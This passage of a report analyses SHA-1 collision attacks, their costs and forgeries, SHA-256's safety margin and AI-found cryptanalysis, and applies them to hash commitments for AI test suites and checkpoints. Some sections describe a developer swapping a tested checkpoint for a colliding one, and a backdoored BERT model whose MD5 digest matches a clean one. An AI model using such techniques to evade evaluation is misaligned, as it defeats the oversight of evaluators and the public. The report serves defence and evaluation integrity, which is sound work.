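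Sixteen months later, *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) presented the full collision, two PDF files with different content and the same SHA-1 digest. The attack, called SHAttered, took about 2^63 hash computations. Its first phase used 6,500 years of CPU time and its second used 110 years of GPU time. A search that uses no weakness in SHA-1 would take 12 million GPU-years, according to the team's website (SHAttered, *We have broken SHA-1 in practice*).

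People disagreed about how much SHAttered would have cost an outsider. Participants in a mailing-list discussion quoted about US$500,000 at Amazon's normal prices and US$100,000 at the lower prices for spare capacity. Ts'o (2017), in *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack*, objected that these figures covered only the second phase. Even at one cent per core-hour, the first phase would have added about US$570,000. The 2015 forecast was close for the GPU phase but left out a large part of the team's actual cost.

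### The chosen-prefix collision of 2020

Leurent and Peyrin produced the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1. They rented 900 gaming GPUs and ran them for two months. The attack takes about 2^63.4 hash computations, close to the figure for SHAttered, although chosen-prefix collisions are harder to find.

The chosen-prefix collision in "SHA-1 is a Shambles" cost US$75,000, partly because GPU rental prices were high at the time and partly because the team lost some time preparing the attack. The paper estimates that repeating it would cost US$45,000, since the attack needs about 107 years on one GTX 1060 GPU, which rented for US$35 a month. With the paper's improvements to the attack, an identical-prefix collision would cost an estimated US$11,000. At the same rental price, the generic search of 2^80 computations would cost about US$4 billion.

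| Year | Result | Hash computations | Saving over 2^80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Identical-prefix attack, on paper | 2^69 | 2,000 times |
| 2013 | Identical-prefix attack, on paper | 2^61 | 520,000 times |
| 2015 | Collision in the compression function only, carried out | 2^57.5 | 5.9 million times |
| 2017 | Identical-prefix collision (SHAttered), carried out | 2^63 | 130,000 times |
| 2020 | Chosen-prefix collision, carried out | 2^63.4 | 100,000 times |
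| 2020 | Identical-prefix attack, estimated | 2^61.2 | 460,000 times |

The figures in the table are inexact because they depend on the machine used. Cryptographers time an attack and divide by the time the same machine takes to compute one hash. GPUs are far faster than ordinary processors, but they lose more of their speed on the irregular calculations of an attack. Leurent and Peyrin therefore rate the attack behind SHAttered at 2^61 hash computations on ordinary processors and 2^64.7 on a GPU. Their identical-prefix attack takes 2^61.2 on the same GPU, so their improvements reduced the computation needed by a factor of about eleven.

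Publishing a second digest of the same file from another weak hash function adds very little protection, even though a forger would have to match both. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a collision in MD5 and SHA-1 at once would take about 2^67.6 computations and cost US$720,000, only sixteen times the price for SHA-1 alone. The two digests together are 288 bits long, and breaking a flawless 288-bit function would take 2^144 computations.

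### The signer's view of a forged lease

A signature on one document is also valid for any other document with the same digest, so neither team needed to steal a private key or break a signature algorithm.

SHAttered illustrates the fraud with a rental agreement. A landlord prepares two PDF leases with the same SHA-1 digest, one with a low rent and one with a high rent, and sends the tenant the low-rent lease. She reads and signs it. The landlord then attaches her signature to the high-rent lease. Anyone who checks the signature with her public key, including a court, will find it valid.

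Reading every word of the lease would not have protected the tenant. Her best evidence is her own copy of the low-rent version. Two different files with the same SHA-1 digest do not arise by accident, so the pair proves that somebody constructed a collision. It doesn't prove who, because a dishonest tenant could have drafted both leases and blamed the landlord. Software can also detect traces of these attacks in one file without the other. Leurent and Peyrin report that one such program, published by Stevens and a colleague at Microsoft, detects their collision too.

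The two PDFs from 2017 differ in only two consecutive 64-byte blocks. This small difference can change a whole page because data near the start of a PDF can determine how a viewer displays the rest. Adding the same ending to both files preserves the collision, so the team had to do the heavy computation only once. Stevens and colleagues announced that after 90 days they would release code that would let anybody turn two suitable images into a pair of PDFs with the same digest. Further forgeries in this format would then take almost no computation.

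A collision can also deceive people when nobody signs anything. Git, a system programmers use to store versions of their software, identifies each version by its SHA-1 digest. According to SHAttered, an attacker could build two collections of source code with the same identifier, one harmless and one with a backdoor, and give them to different people. The recipients could compare identifiers and still believe they had the same code. This is close to opening one commitment as two different files. The attacker would need to compute a new collision, because the published one works only for files that start like the team's PDFs.

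The published pair of colliding PDFs caused trouble even without an attacker. Subversion, an older system for storing software versions, used SHA-1 to avoid keeping two copies of the same file. Adding the PDFs to the Subversion archive of WebKit, a browser project, corrupted the archive, and some archives corrupted this way accepted no further changes. The SHAttered team knew of no case in which anyone had used a SHA-1 collision for fraud.

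### The PGP forgery

Leurent and Peyrin tested their collision on PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email and software. A PGP user's certificate contains a public key and a name or picture. Users can vouch for one another instead of relying on a central authority. Somebody who has checked that a key belongs to Alice signs her certificate, and people who trust that signer then trust the key.

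The attacker creates two keys, knowing the private half of both, and makes two certificates with the same SHA-1 digest. One has the attacker's own name and picture, and the other has the name of the victim, Alice. The attacker shows the first certificate to someone whose judgement others trust, who sees that the face matches the picture and signs. Because the digests match, the signature is just as valid when the attacker copies it to the certificate in Alice's name. The attacker can then sign documents as Alice, who takes no part and may never hear of it, using a key that a trusted person appears to have vouched for.

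An identical-prefix collision would not have been enough, because the two certificates differ before the colliding blocks start. Each certificate gives the length of its key near the beginning, and one key is 8,192 bits long while the other is 6,144. The names come after the colliding blocks, so the attacker can compute the collision before choosing a victim and, as Leurent and Peyrin point out, reuse it against many victims. In a website certificate, the name comes before the key, so a forger needs a new collision for each name.

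The forgery leaves traces. Brinkmann (2020), in *"SHA-1 is a Shambles" and forging PGP WoT signatures*, told the developers of the PGP standard that the attack is "not stealthy". The victim's name is hidden in the attacker's picture file, and remains of the picture are hidden in the key that bears the victim's name. A suspicious person could find either, before or after the signing. Ordinary users don't examine certificates byte by byte, so these traces help an investigator more than the signer.

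The demonstration showed that the attack works, but it did not reveal a widespread danger to PGP users. Leurent and Peyrin scanned public key collections and found that roughly 1% of the identity signatures made in 2019 still used SHA-1. They dated their own two keys far in the future so that nobody could misuse them. They also warned the developers of GnuPG, the main free PGP program, and its current version began rejecting new SHA-1 identity signatures before the paper came out.

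### An attacker who prepares both files

In the lease example, the PGP forgery and the forged certificate authority of 2008, the attacker prepared both files before anyone signed anything. If the tenant had written the lease herself, the landlord would have needed a second preimage, meaning a different file with the same hash as hers.

Collision attacks do not help a forger match the hash of a file that is already fixed, because they depend on the freedom to adjust both files. A generic search for such a match, called a second preimage, would take about 2^160 attempts in SHA-1, more than 10^29 times the work of Leurent and Peyrin's attack. By the end of 2008 an ordinary PC could find an MD5 collision in seconds, but Sotirov and colleagues still had no way to copy the signature from a certificate they had not designed.

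The attacker must also know in advance what the signer will add near the beginning of the file. A certificate authority inserts a serial number there, before the key. If the serial number is unpredictable, the attacker cannot prepare a matching pair, because the computation takes days or months and must start from the exact content before the colliding blocks. The rules for website certificates therefore require at least 64 random bits in the serial number. An evaluator can use the same defence by sending a developer a fresh random string to place in front of a committed file.

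To prevent the forgery, an unpredictable addition by the signer has to come before the colliding blocks. In the PGP case, the signer added the exact time of signing, which the attacker could not predict, but PGP hashes it after the certificate. By then SHA-1 had reached the same internal state for both certificates, so adding the same ending to each still produced matching hashes. Likewise, a tenant who insists on an extra clause at the end of the file gains no protection if the landlord can add the same clause to the other lease.

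### Gutmann's objection

Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures "now offer virtually no security in practice". On the day their paper appeared, Gutmann (2020) replied in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks* that this was too sweeping. He would limit the claim to cases where the attacker has two months and tens of thousands of dollars to prepare a forgery. He added that the demonstration depended on putting arbitrary data into the signed message. He said he wanted to help people who still had SHA-1 in older products judge where the main risks lay, not to play down the result. In 2017 he had made a similar point about SHAttered, which in his view took "a nation-state's worth of resources".

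Whether an attacker can use a collision may depend on how much time they have to compute it. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers may sign a record of their opening messages, and some still used SHA-1 for this in 2020. An attacker could in theory exploit a chosen-prefix collision there, but would have to compute it while the connection was being set up, usually within seconds. Leurent and Peyrin call this far from practical. A landlord forging a lease has no such deadline and can spend the two months needed to compute a collision before showing anyone the document. Anyone who decides when to publish a commitment can also take that time.

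The argument about money is weaker. Three years after Gutmann spoke of a nation-state, two academics paid for a stronger attack out of a research budget. An attacker can also use one PGP collision for more than one forgery. A single US$45,000 collision used against a thousand people would cost US$45 per person. Spending US$45,000 would still deter somebody who wanted to cheat on one month's rent, but it is small compared with the value of a large contract or a widely used piece of software.

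Gutmann's remark about arbitrary data points to a limit on forgery that does not depend on the price. The colliding blocks look like noise, and a forger needs somewhere to put them. In a short plain-text lease, 128 bytes of gibberish would be conspicuous, but a PDF or a picture has plenty of room for data that no viewer displays. Public keys are even better for hiding the blocks because they already look random. Sotirov and colleagues note that colliding data in a key would not arouse suspicion even in somebody who checked every bit. The protection therefore depends largely on the file format.

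His list omits the most important condition, that the victim has to sign a file the attacker prepared. Somebody who signed only documents she wrote herself, on a computer she controlled, was still fairly safe with SHA-1 in 2020, so "virtually no security", taken literally, is too strong for her. But the person who checks a signature usually cannot tell who drafted the document. A tenant's valid SHA-1 signature on a lease looks the same whether the tenant or the landlord wrote the lease, but if the landlord wrote it, the signature is weak evidence of what the tenant agreed to. For anyone who has to rely on such a signature, Leurent and Peyrin's verdict is more accurate than Gutmann's correction.

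## How SHA-1 was retired and how well SHA-256 is holding

Twelve years before anyone published a SHA-1 collision, cryptographers had shown on paper that the function was failing, but most people were late to act on the warning. An evaluator who commits to a test set with SHA-256 today relies on a similar warning arriving in time, and on people acting on it.

### From the first attack to the last deadline

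| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | First attack on the whole of SHA-1, on paper |
| March 2006 | NIST tells US agencies to stop using it for signatures |
| January 2011 | NIST deprecates it for new signatures |
| End of 2013 | NIST bans it for new signatures |
| January 2017 | Certificate authorities no longer issue SHA-1 certificates |
| February 2017 | First public collision |
| January 2020 | First public chosen-prefix collision |
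| December 2022 | NIST announces that all remaining uses will end |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for the last uses |

In March 2006, NIST told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 "as soon as practical" for signatures, timestamps and other uses that need collision resistance (NIST, 2022). After 2010, they had to use the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, for these purposes.

That deadline was not met. In January 2011 NIST only *deprecated* SHA-1 for new signatures, which *Transitions* (Barker and Roginsky, 2015) defines as allowing continued use at some risk to the user. It banned that use three years later. Dark Reading's *NIST Finally Retires SHA-1* (2022) reports that the ban also covered verifying signatures, but NIST's notices of 2012 and 2015 let agencies keep verifying old ones.

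Even so, the ban took effect three years before the first public collision. The margin was much smaller for website certificates, where SecurityWeek dates the end of SHA-1 to 1 January 2017, less than two months before SHAttered. Mozilla and Microsoft stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates that year, according to Stackscale's *SHA-1 cryptographic algorithm’s end of useful life*. By then, according to the 2015 cost forecast, criminals could already afford a collision.

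NIST's retirement notice for SHA-1, updated in April 2026, still gives 31 December 2030 as the final date. After that, the US government will not buy encryption products that use SHA-1. The paperwork has moved slowly. NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2023) announced that SHA-1 would be removed from the official standard, but nobody had started drafting the new text at that point. In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, Barker and Roginsky (2024) proposed a detailed schedule, which Encryption Consulting still lists as a draft.

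The draft would also retire all hash functions with 224-bit digests at the end of 2030. NIST wants to raise its minimum strength from 112 bits to 128, and the 224-bit digests that Carlini and colleagues published would not meet the new minimum. Those digests are safe for documents that will be opened within months, but anyone who commits to a file for ten years should use a digest of at least 256 bits.

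### Why withdrawal took so long

For twelve years after the 2005 attack, people who put off replacing SHA-1 could point out that nobody had produced a collision. The attack required far too much computation to be practical, and replacing a hash function costs money immediately.

Many uses of SHA-1 also do not depend on collision resistance. NIST continued to allow such uses, including deriving keys, generating random numbers and computing authentication codes (tags that only holders of a secret key can produce). SHA-1 therefore remained in software libraries, where a programmer could still pick it for the wrong purpose.

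SHA-1 is also still needed for old records. Barker and Roginsky noted in 2015 that a large quantity of data had older, weaker protection and that people would still have to decrypt it or verify its signatures. For the same reason, NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available after 2030.

Finally, a website cannot switch to a SHA-256 certificate until its visitors' browsers can check one. Government suppliers wait longer because NIST's validation programme must approve each encryption module, and applications pile up before deadlines. In 2022 NIST gave these suppliers eight years' notice to stop using SHA-1.

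### Git's move to SHA-256

Git shows how hard it is to replace a hash function once it is part of a record. Its first version, released in April 2005, relied on SHA-1 even though the attack on SHA-1 had been announced two months earlier.

In Git, each saved version contains the digest of its files and the digest of the version before it. Changing an old version therefore changes every later identifier, which makes tampering evident but also means that nobody can replace the hash function for one version alone. Converting a project gives every version a new identifier, so links in old bug reports stop working and signatures on old versions no longer match.

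In May 2017, three months after SHAttered, Git's developers made a collision-detecting form of SHA-1 the default in version 2.13 as a temporary measure. It gives the same digests as ordinary SHA-1 but checks each file for traces of an attack. They added experimental support for SHA-256 in October 2020 and dropped the "experimental" label in August 2023. In 2024 they listed SHA-256 as the planned default for new projects in version 3.0. Existing projects keep SHA-1 unless their owners convert them. Hosting services were slower, and in 2025 GitHub, the largest, did not yet accept SHA-256 projects.

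The collision detector, written by Stevens and a Microsoft colleague, also detects the 2020 collision. Known attacks on SHA-1 rely on a limited set of patterns in which the bits of two blocks differ. For each of 32 patterns, the program checks whether a block could belong to a colliding pair by reconstructing the missing partner and testing whether both lead to the same internal state. If they do, Git rejects the file. The probability of a false alarm is below 2^−90, so an alarm is very strong evidence of an attack. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence that there was no attack, because the program would miss one that used a pattern outside its list. The detector also protects only people who run it.

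### Attacks on shortened versions of SHA-256

SHA-256 splits each 512-bit block into 16 words of 32 bits. A fixed formula extends these to 64 words, and the function mixes one word into its internal state in each of 64 steps. As with SHA-1, cryptographers test attacks on shortened versions that stop early, for example after 31 steps. The number of steps they can break gives a rough measure of the safety margin.

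| Published | Steps, out of 64 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 31 | Attack on paper |
| 2024 | 31 | Collision carried out |
| February 2026 | 37 | Attack on paper |
| May 2026 | 35 | Collision carried out |
| June 2026 | 36 | 2^58.1 computations, within practical reach |
| June 2026 | 38 | 2^104.3 computations, on paper |

The record for collision attacks on SHA-256 stood at 31 steps for more than a decade. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, explain that going further required new ways for differences between two blocks to cancel out, which researchers had been constructing by hand. They automated the search and extended the attack to 37 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, made collisions practical for 35 steps using solvers, which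 are programs that search for a solution to a very large set of logical conditions.

The 35-step attack also shows why such a collision does not carry over to the full function. The two blocks differ in nine of their first 35 words, none after the 23rd. The differences cancel in the internal state, which then stays the same for both blocks through step 35, so the shortened function gives the same digest. The formula calculates the 36th word from four earlier ones, and exactly one of these, the 21st, differs between the blocks. The 36th word must therefore differ too, and the states separate again at step 36. After another 28 steps of mixing, the two digests are no more likely to match than those of unrelated files.

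Attackers can try to move the differences to later words, but they soon lose control because they choose only the first 16 words freely and the formula fixes the rest. *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly this makes attacks harder. Its 36-step attack needs about a thirtieth of the computation behind SHAttered. Two more steps multiply the work by about 80 trillion, so a machine computing a billion billion digests per second would need about 800,000 years for the 38-step attack. At 39 steps, the method no longer gives an effective attack on SHA-256.

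Preimage attacks, which look for a file that yields a given digest, have reached more steps than collision attacks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the record from 45 steps to 47 in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*, also only in theory. The higher number does not mean preimages are easier to find than collisions, because a preimage attack only has to take less work than the generic 2^256, while a collision attack has to beat 2^128.

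SHA-256 is in a much better position than SHA-1 was in 2005, when cryptographers had an attack on all 80 steps of SHA-1. The best published collision attack on SHA-256 covers 38 of its 64 steps. The sudden progress in 2026 is still a reason for some caution, since the previous record may have lasted twelve years partly because search tools were limited, and not only because the function is strong.

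### What AI has changed

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, and for about US$100,000, the model found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that halves its effective key length. For the smallest version, this cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 operations to 2^38.

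The second attack was on AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. It applies to a version shortened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The model made the best earlier attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

Anthropic reported only small gains against hash functions. The model improved attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a hash function for specialised proof systems, by less than a factor of ten. Even with an 800-fold improvement, the 38-step attack on SHA-256 would need about 2^94.7 computations and would not cover the remaining 26 steps.

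Aumasson (2026), who co-designed the hash function BLAKE3, argues in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that the contrast between HAWK and AES is no coincidence. He points out that most public-key schemes rest on a mathematical object with a clean structure, which an attacker can also reason about. Designers of ciphers and hash functions try to remove all such structure. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (bitwise comparisons), and he says there is no simpler way to describe it. This leaves attackers mostly with *differential cryptanalysis*, which traces how a difference between two inputs spreads through the steps. He believes researchers have studied these attacks so thoroughly that language models are unlikely to find a new class of attack.

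The cryptographer Matthew Green takes a similar view in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). He compares designing such ciphers to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. He leaves more room for surprise, since he thinks AI may eventually make progress with entirely new techniques.

Aumasson's point about structure is persuasive, but his claim that the territory is well explored is less so. The 2026 records for SHA-256 came after twelve years without a new step, and they required only a better search using differential cryptanalysis. Anthropic also reported a large gain against LEA, a cipher built from additions, rotations and XORs. The best published analysis of 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 message pairs, while Mythos found an attack that needs fewer than 2^30 and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. LEA has received far less scrutiny than SHA-256,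 so the result does not transfer directly, but it shows that a model can sometimes make large improvements even without mathematical structure to exploit.

Aumasson's broader prediction, that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, soon looked doubtful. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public.

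The joint statement does not name any hash function or any affected algorithm. It says the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. This is mildly reassuring about SHA-256, because one of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds signatures from hash functions and allows SHA-256 as one of them. But SLH-DSA depends mainly on properties close to second-preimage resistance, so it could remain secure under a collision attack that would break a commitment.

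Other clues point to public-key cryptography. Three days before the joint statement, the US National Security Agency published guidance telling operators to look for a list of older algorithms, all of them public-key methods. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many of today's digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and notes that RSA, an older public-key method, remains acceptable. Both conclusions are still inferences. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not say anyone has broken or weakened the listed algorithms, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says the short statement from NIST (2026) names none of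 them.

### Renewing a commitment while its hash still holds

Suppose an evaluator publishes the SHA-256 digest of a test suite in December 2026 and opens the commitment in 2036. In 2033, someone finds a practical way to make SHA-256 collisions. The evaluator still cannot swap the suite, because that would take a second preimage.

This reasoning works only if readers have proof that the digest dates from 2026. If collisions are practical to compute by 2034, a dishonest evaluator could make two colliding suites that year, publish their shared digest and claim it was eight years old.

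That proof often depends on a signature. A *trusted timestamp* is a signed statement by an independent service that a digest existed at a given time. Anyone who can forge the service's signature in 2034 could produce a timestamp dated 2026, even if SHA-256 remains secure, because the signature also depends on a public-key algorithm. According to Encryption Consulting, NIST's proposed timeline disallows RSA and the common elliptic-curve signatures after 2035 but does not list SHA-2 or SHA-3. Under that timeline, a timestamp signed with one of these signature algorithms in December 2026 would lose its official backing in less than ten years. Soghoian reports that NIST is preparing a faster schedule.

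The 2024 draft by Barker and Roginsky takes a strict view of such records. Software may still check a signature made with a retired algorithm, but by default it should give the data no more trust than "unprotected data". An old record needs new protection before it reaches that stage:

1. While the old hash function and the old timestamp's signature are still secure, the owner collects the committed file, the salt, the old digest and the old timestamp.
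2. The owner hashes all of these together with a newer function, for example one from the SHA-3 family.
3. The owner publishes the new digest and obtains a timestamp for it, signed with a current algorithm.
4. At the opening, the inspector checks that the same file and salt match both digests, and that both timestamps are valid.

If the owner renews in 2030, the new timestamp proves that the old one already existed in 2030, when nobody could forge it. Without the old timestamp, the new record would show only that the file existed by 2030. The renewal must also cover the file itself, because if the owner hashes only the old digest, the link between the file and that digest still depends on SHA-256, and a later second-preimage attack could break it. Hashing a 140-gigabyte checkpoint again takes minutes, so the main burden is storing the file and its salt for the whole period.

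Outsiders can do part of this work by obtaining new timestamps for digests that are already public, but they cannot hash a secret file. A registry with thousands of entries could combine the digests in a hash tree and renew all their dates with one timestamp on the root. This would preserve the dates even if a developer lost interest, but it would not provide the extra protection of hashing the file again.

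A careful evaluator can also publish two digests, one from SHA-256 and one from SHA-3. Adding MD5 to SHA-1 gave little extra security because both were already weak. With two sound functions of different design, a cheat needs one pair of files that collides in both, so the commitment stays binding as long as either function resists collisions. After the 2005 attack on SHA-1, NIST ran the competition that produced SHA-3, so a tested alternative already exists. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) recommends building systems that can switch algorithms without a complete rebuild. Ben-Sasson runs a company that develops hash-based proofs and has a stake in the debate, but the advice is easy to follow for a commitment because the record only has to name the hash function next to each digest.

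Renewing a commitment every two or three years is safer than waiting for a published attack. An owner who waited for one on the full SHA-1 function would still have had twelve years to renew before the first public collision, and no such attack on SHA-256 has appeared. But the next warning may not be public, since Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding both their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

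## What the SHA-1 record implies for committed test sets and checkpoints

The closest public example of a dishonest pre-registration is *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2007). A year before the vote, the researchers announced that they had worked out the result on a PlayStation 3. To avoid influencing voters, they published only the MD5 digest of a PDF with the winner's name. Further down the same web page, they admitted that they had made twelve PDFs with this digest, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama and Paris Hilton. After the election, they could have shown the file with the right name and thrown the others away.

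Making twelve files match took eleven chosen-prefix collisions, because each collision merged two hashes into one. Each took less than two days on a PlayStation 3 and an ordinary PC. At Leurent and Peyrin's estimate of US$45,000 per collision, doing the same with SHA-1 would cost about US$495,000 for twelve files, or US$45,000 for two.

The cheat has to prepare every version before publishing the digest. *Attacks on hash functions and applications* (Stevens, 2012) describes a more ambitious attack by the cryptographers John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno, in which the cheat writes the text after the event and then makes it fit the digest. Stevens considered this far from feasible in practice, even for MD5. A cheat who forecasts an election therefore runs a small risk that the winner is not in any of the prepared versions. An evaluator who wants to choose a pass threshold after seeing the score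 runs less risk, because two or three thresholds would cover most outcomes.

### Who would have to cheat

Whether the SHA-1 collisions matter for a commitment depends on who might cheat and whether that person can influence the file before it is hashed.

| Possible cheat | Control over the file before hashing | Property that prevents the cheating | Does SHA-1 still have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who prepares the suite | Complete | Collision resistance | No |
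| Developer who prepares the checkpoint | Complete | Collision resistance | No |
| Outsider who alters an honest party's file after it was fixed | None | Second-preimage resistance | Yes, as far as anyone has shown |
| Contributor who supplies part of a suite that an honest evaluator hashes | Partial | Collision resistance, unless unpredictable data comes first | No |

In the earlier example, a model passed because its score of 81% was below the 85% threshold. An evaluator who had two test suites with the same SHA-1 digest, one with a threshold of 85% and the other with 80%, could decide after the run whether the model passes. A developer who had two checkpoints with the same digest could submit the more cautious one for testing and release the other.

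Such a fraud would be harder to expose than a forged lease or certificate. The tenant has her own copy of the lease she signed. Stevens points out that in a dispute over a forged certificate, the certificate authority can help find the genuine one, and comparing the two reveals the fraud. With a commitment, the cheat never has to show anyone else the unopened version.

Collision attacks do not help an outsider replace an honest developer's checkpoint. The outsider would need a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash as the original. For a 140-gigabyte file, finding one would take about 2^129 attempts with SHA-1.

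Much of the hashing that AI developers and researchers already do protects against outsiders and accidents. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) is a language model trained on computers around the world. Each computer that generated training data compared the SHA-256 digest of its downloaded checkpoint with a reference digest, and discarded the file if the two digests differed. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found through a routine check that a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B, a public research model, contained identical weights under different checkpoint labels.

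These checks rely on an honest source. *BadEngram* (2026), a study of hidden manipulation in language models, includes a program that compares every file of a model with a signed list of digests. The program rejected a checkpoint after the researchers tampered with six of its components, but they note that it cannot detect harmful files that the producer itself signed. A developer that already publishes digests with its models therefore has good protection against tampering, but the digests do not necessarily protect the public from the developer.

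Experts often write test items for an evaluator. If a dishonest expert had a second version of the suite with the same digest, they could claim that the evaluator had committed to different questions.

The forged certificate authority of 2008 is a close precedent. The attackers supplied part of a certificate, and an honest company added a serial number and dates before hashing it. The attackers had to guess these additions in advance and, Stevens reports, succeeded on their fourth attempt. A dishonest contributor would similarly have to know everything that comes before their part of the hashed file.

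A secret salt at the front of the file prevents this if the honest evaluator draws it at random after receiving the contributions. The salt does not protect against a dishonest evaluator, who can choose it before looking for a collision. An evaluator who hashes each contributed file separately should give each file its own salt, because otherwise the contributor controls the entire input to the hash function.

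### Why pre-registration depends on collision resistance

Pre-registration exists because readers may not trust the party that makes the plan. That party also writes the file and decides when to publish the digest, so it can spend as long as it wants looking for a collision. A commitment therefore needs collision resistance, which SHA-1 no longer provides.

NIST identified the danger long before anyone produced a SHA-1 collision. After a workshop in late 2005, it concluded that the new attack mainly affected uses, such as timestamping, in which one party prepares a message, a second signs it and third parties verify the signature. In a timestamped commitment, the developer likewise prepares a checkpoint, a timestamp service signs the digest, and the public checks it.

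A dishonest developer has cheaper ways to cheat than a US$45,000 collision, which is probably not the most likely method. It could register many variants of a model separately and open only the best result, or test the model in private first. An evaluator can make those options harder with a public registry and by withholding the test, but neither measure helps if one registered digest can stand for two files. A commitment is mainly useful to people who do not already trust the developer, and a SHA-1 commitment gives them hardly more assurance than the developer's word.

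### The status of old SHA-1 commitments

Suppose an evaluator published the SHA-1 digest of a test suite in 2012 and reveals the suite today. If the evaluator was honest, the collisions of 2017 and 2020 do not undo the commitment, because nobody can use them to produce another file with that digest. But a sceptic has to consider whether the evaluator could have prepared two files with the same digest in 2012.

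The risk therefore depends on how strong collision attacks were on the day the digest became public. Later collision attacks do not help, because after that day even the evaluator would need a second preimage. Leurent and Peyrin put the best chosen-prefix attack published by 2013 at 2^77.1 computations, their 2019 attack at 2^67.1, and the improved version they carried out that year and published in 2020 at 2^63.4. At 2020 computing prices, these would cost roughly US$600 million, US$600,000 and US$45,000. Identical-prefix collisions were much cheaper in the earlier years, but they put tighter limits on how the two files can differ. These figures cover only public attacks, so a government agency may have been able to do better.

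A SHA-1 commitment from before 2013 is therefore still fairly good evidence against cheating by most developers and evaluators, while one from late 2019 or later is very weak evidence. GnuPG, the PGP program, applies a similar cut-off and rejects SHA-1 identity signatures dated after 19 January 2019. It can use the signature's date because the person who signs and dates it is usually honest, and the forger is somebody else. The party that dates a commitment is the one under suspicion, so a cut-off for commitments works only if there is independent proof of the date.

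A signed timestamp may not be enough. Leurent and Peyrin noted in 2020 that many timestamp services apparently still accepted SHA-1 digests. The signatures may also be at risk. *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Mozilla's understanding that the recent advance affects at least one widely used public-key system. A digest printed in a newspaper, or copied at the time into many independent archives, does not depend on a timestamp service or its signatures.

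The owner of an old SHA-1 commitment can also make it more credible. If the test has not taken place yet, they can publish a SHA-256 digest of the same file now. If the result is already known, a new digest comes too late, but the owner can publish the file and let others run Git's collision detector on it. A suite of plain-text questions that contains no unexplained data and passes the detector would satisfy most reasonable sceptics.

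### Do the forgeries carry over to model files?

The PDF and PGP forgeries relied on formats that leave room for data people do not see. Someone could argue that the danger is limited to such formats, and that test suites and checkpoints are different. The public examples suggest otherwise, at least for model files:

| Year | Files with the same digest | Difference between them | Hash function |
|---|---|---|---|
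| 2007 | Twelve PDFs | Predicted election winner | MD5 |
| 2008 | Two certificates | Ordinary website or certificate authority | MD5 |
| 2017 | Two PDFs | Visible content | SHA-1 |
| 2020 | Two PGP certificates | Key and owner's name | SHA-1 |
| 2023 | Two sets of BERT weights | One has a backdoor | MD5 |
| 2023 | Two copies of CIFAR-10 | One has manipulated training data | MD5 |

The last two pairs come from *Seeing Is Not Always Believing* (Deng, Zhang and Shao, 2023). BERT is an early language model from Google, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small images used to train and test image classifiers. The two BERT files have the same MD5 digest and the same size, 438 megabytes. Both models were 92.3% accurate on ordinary test sentences, so an accuracy test would not have told them apart. When a sentence contained a secret trigger, the model with the backdoor gave the attacker's chosen answer every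 time, while the clean model gave it 5.1% of the time.

Deng and colleagues considered a different fraud, in which a website gives most visitors the clean model and selected victims the manipulated one. They also used MD5, which takes far less computation to attack than SHA-1. Nobody appears to have published a SHA-1 collision between two model files or two datasets, or a collision between two AI safety tests under any hash function.

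The lack of a demonstrated SHA-1 collision between checkpoints is only weak reassurance. Deng and colleagues used a chosen-prefix collision, and Leurent and Peyrin have shown that SHA-1 allows those too. The lack of a demonstration may be due to the cost, or to little interest in attacking a function that was already being phased out. It would be imprudent to treat a SHA-1 digest of a checkpoint as binding just because nobody has yet paid for the attack.

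For test suites, the risk depends more on the file format. In 2017 Stevens listed file types for which researchers had demonstrated threats from identical-prefix collisions, the weaker kind. The list, quoted in the PDF Association's *SHA-1 breaks but PDF 2.0 deprecates it*, includes PDF and Word documents, JPEG and TIFF images, file archives and signed software. It doesn't include plain text, but many suites contain images or documents, and evaluators often pack the files into an archive.

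A restricted format can block a particular forgery. CAcert, which certifies PGP keys, was still signing with SHA-1 in early 2020. Leurent and Peyrin could not have used their forgery against it directly because CAcert does not sign pictures. They still called its use of SHA-1 an important security risk, since another forgery might not need a picture.

### Defences

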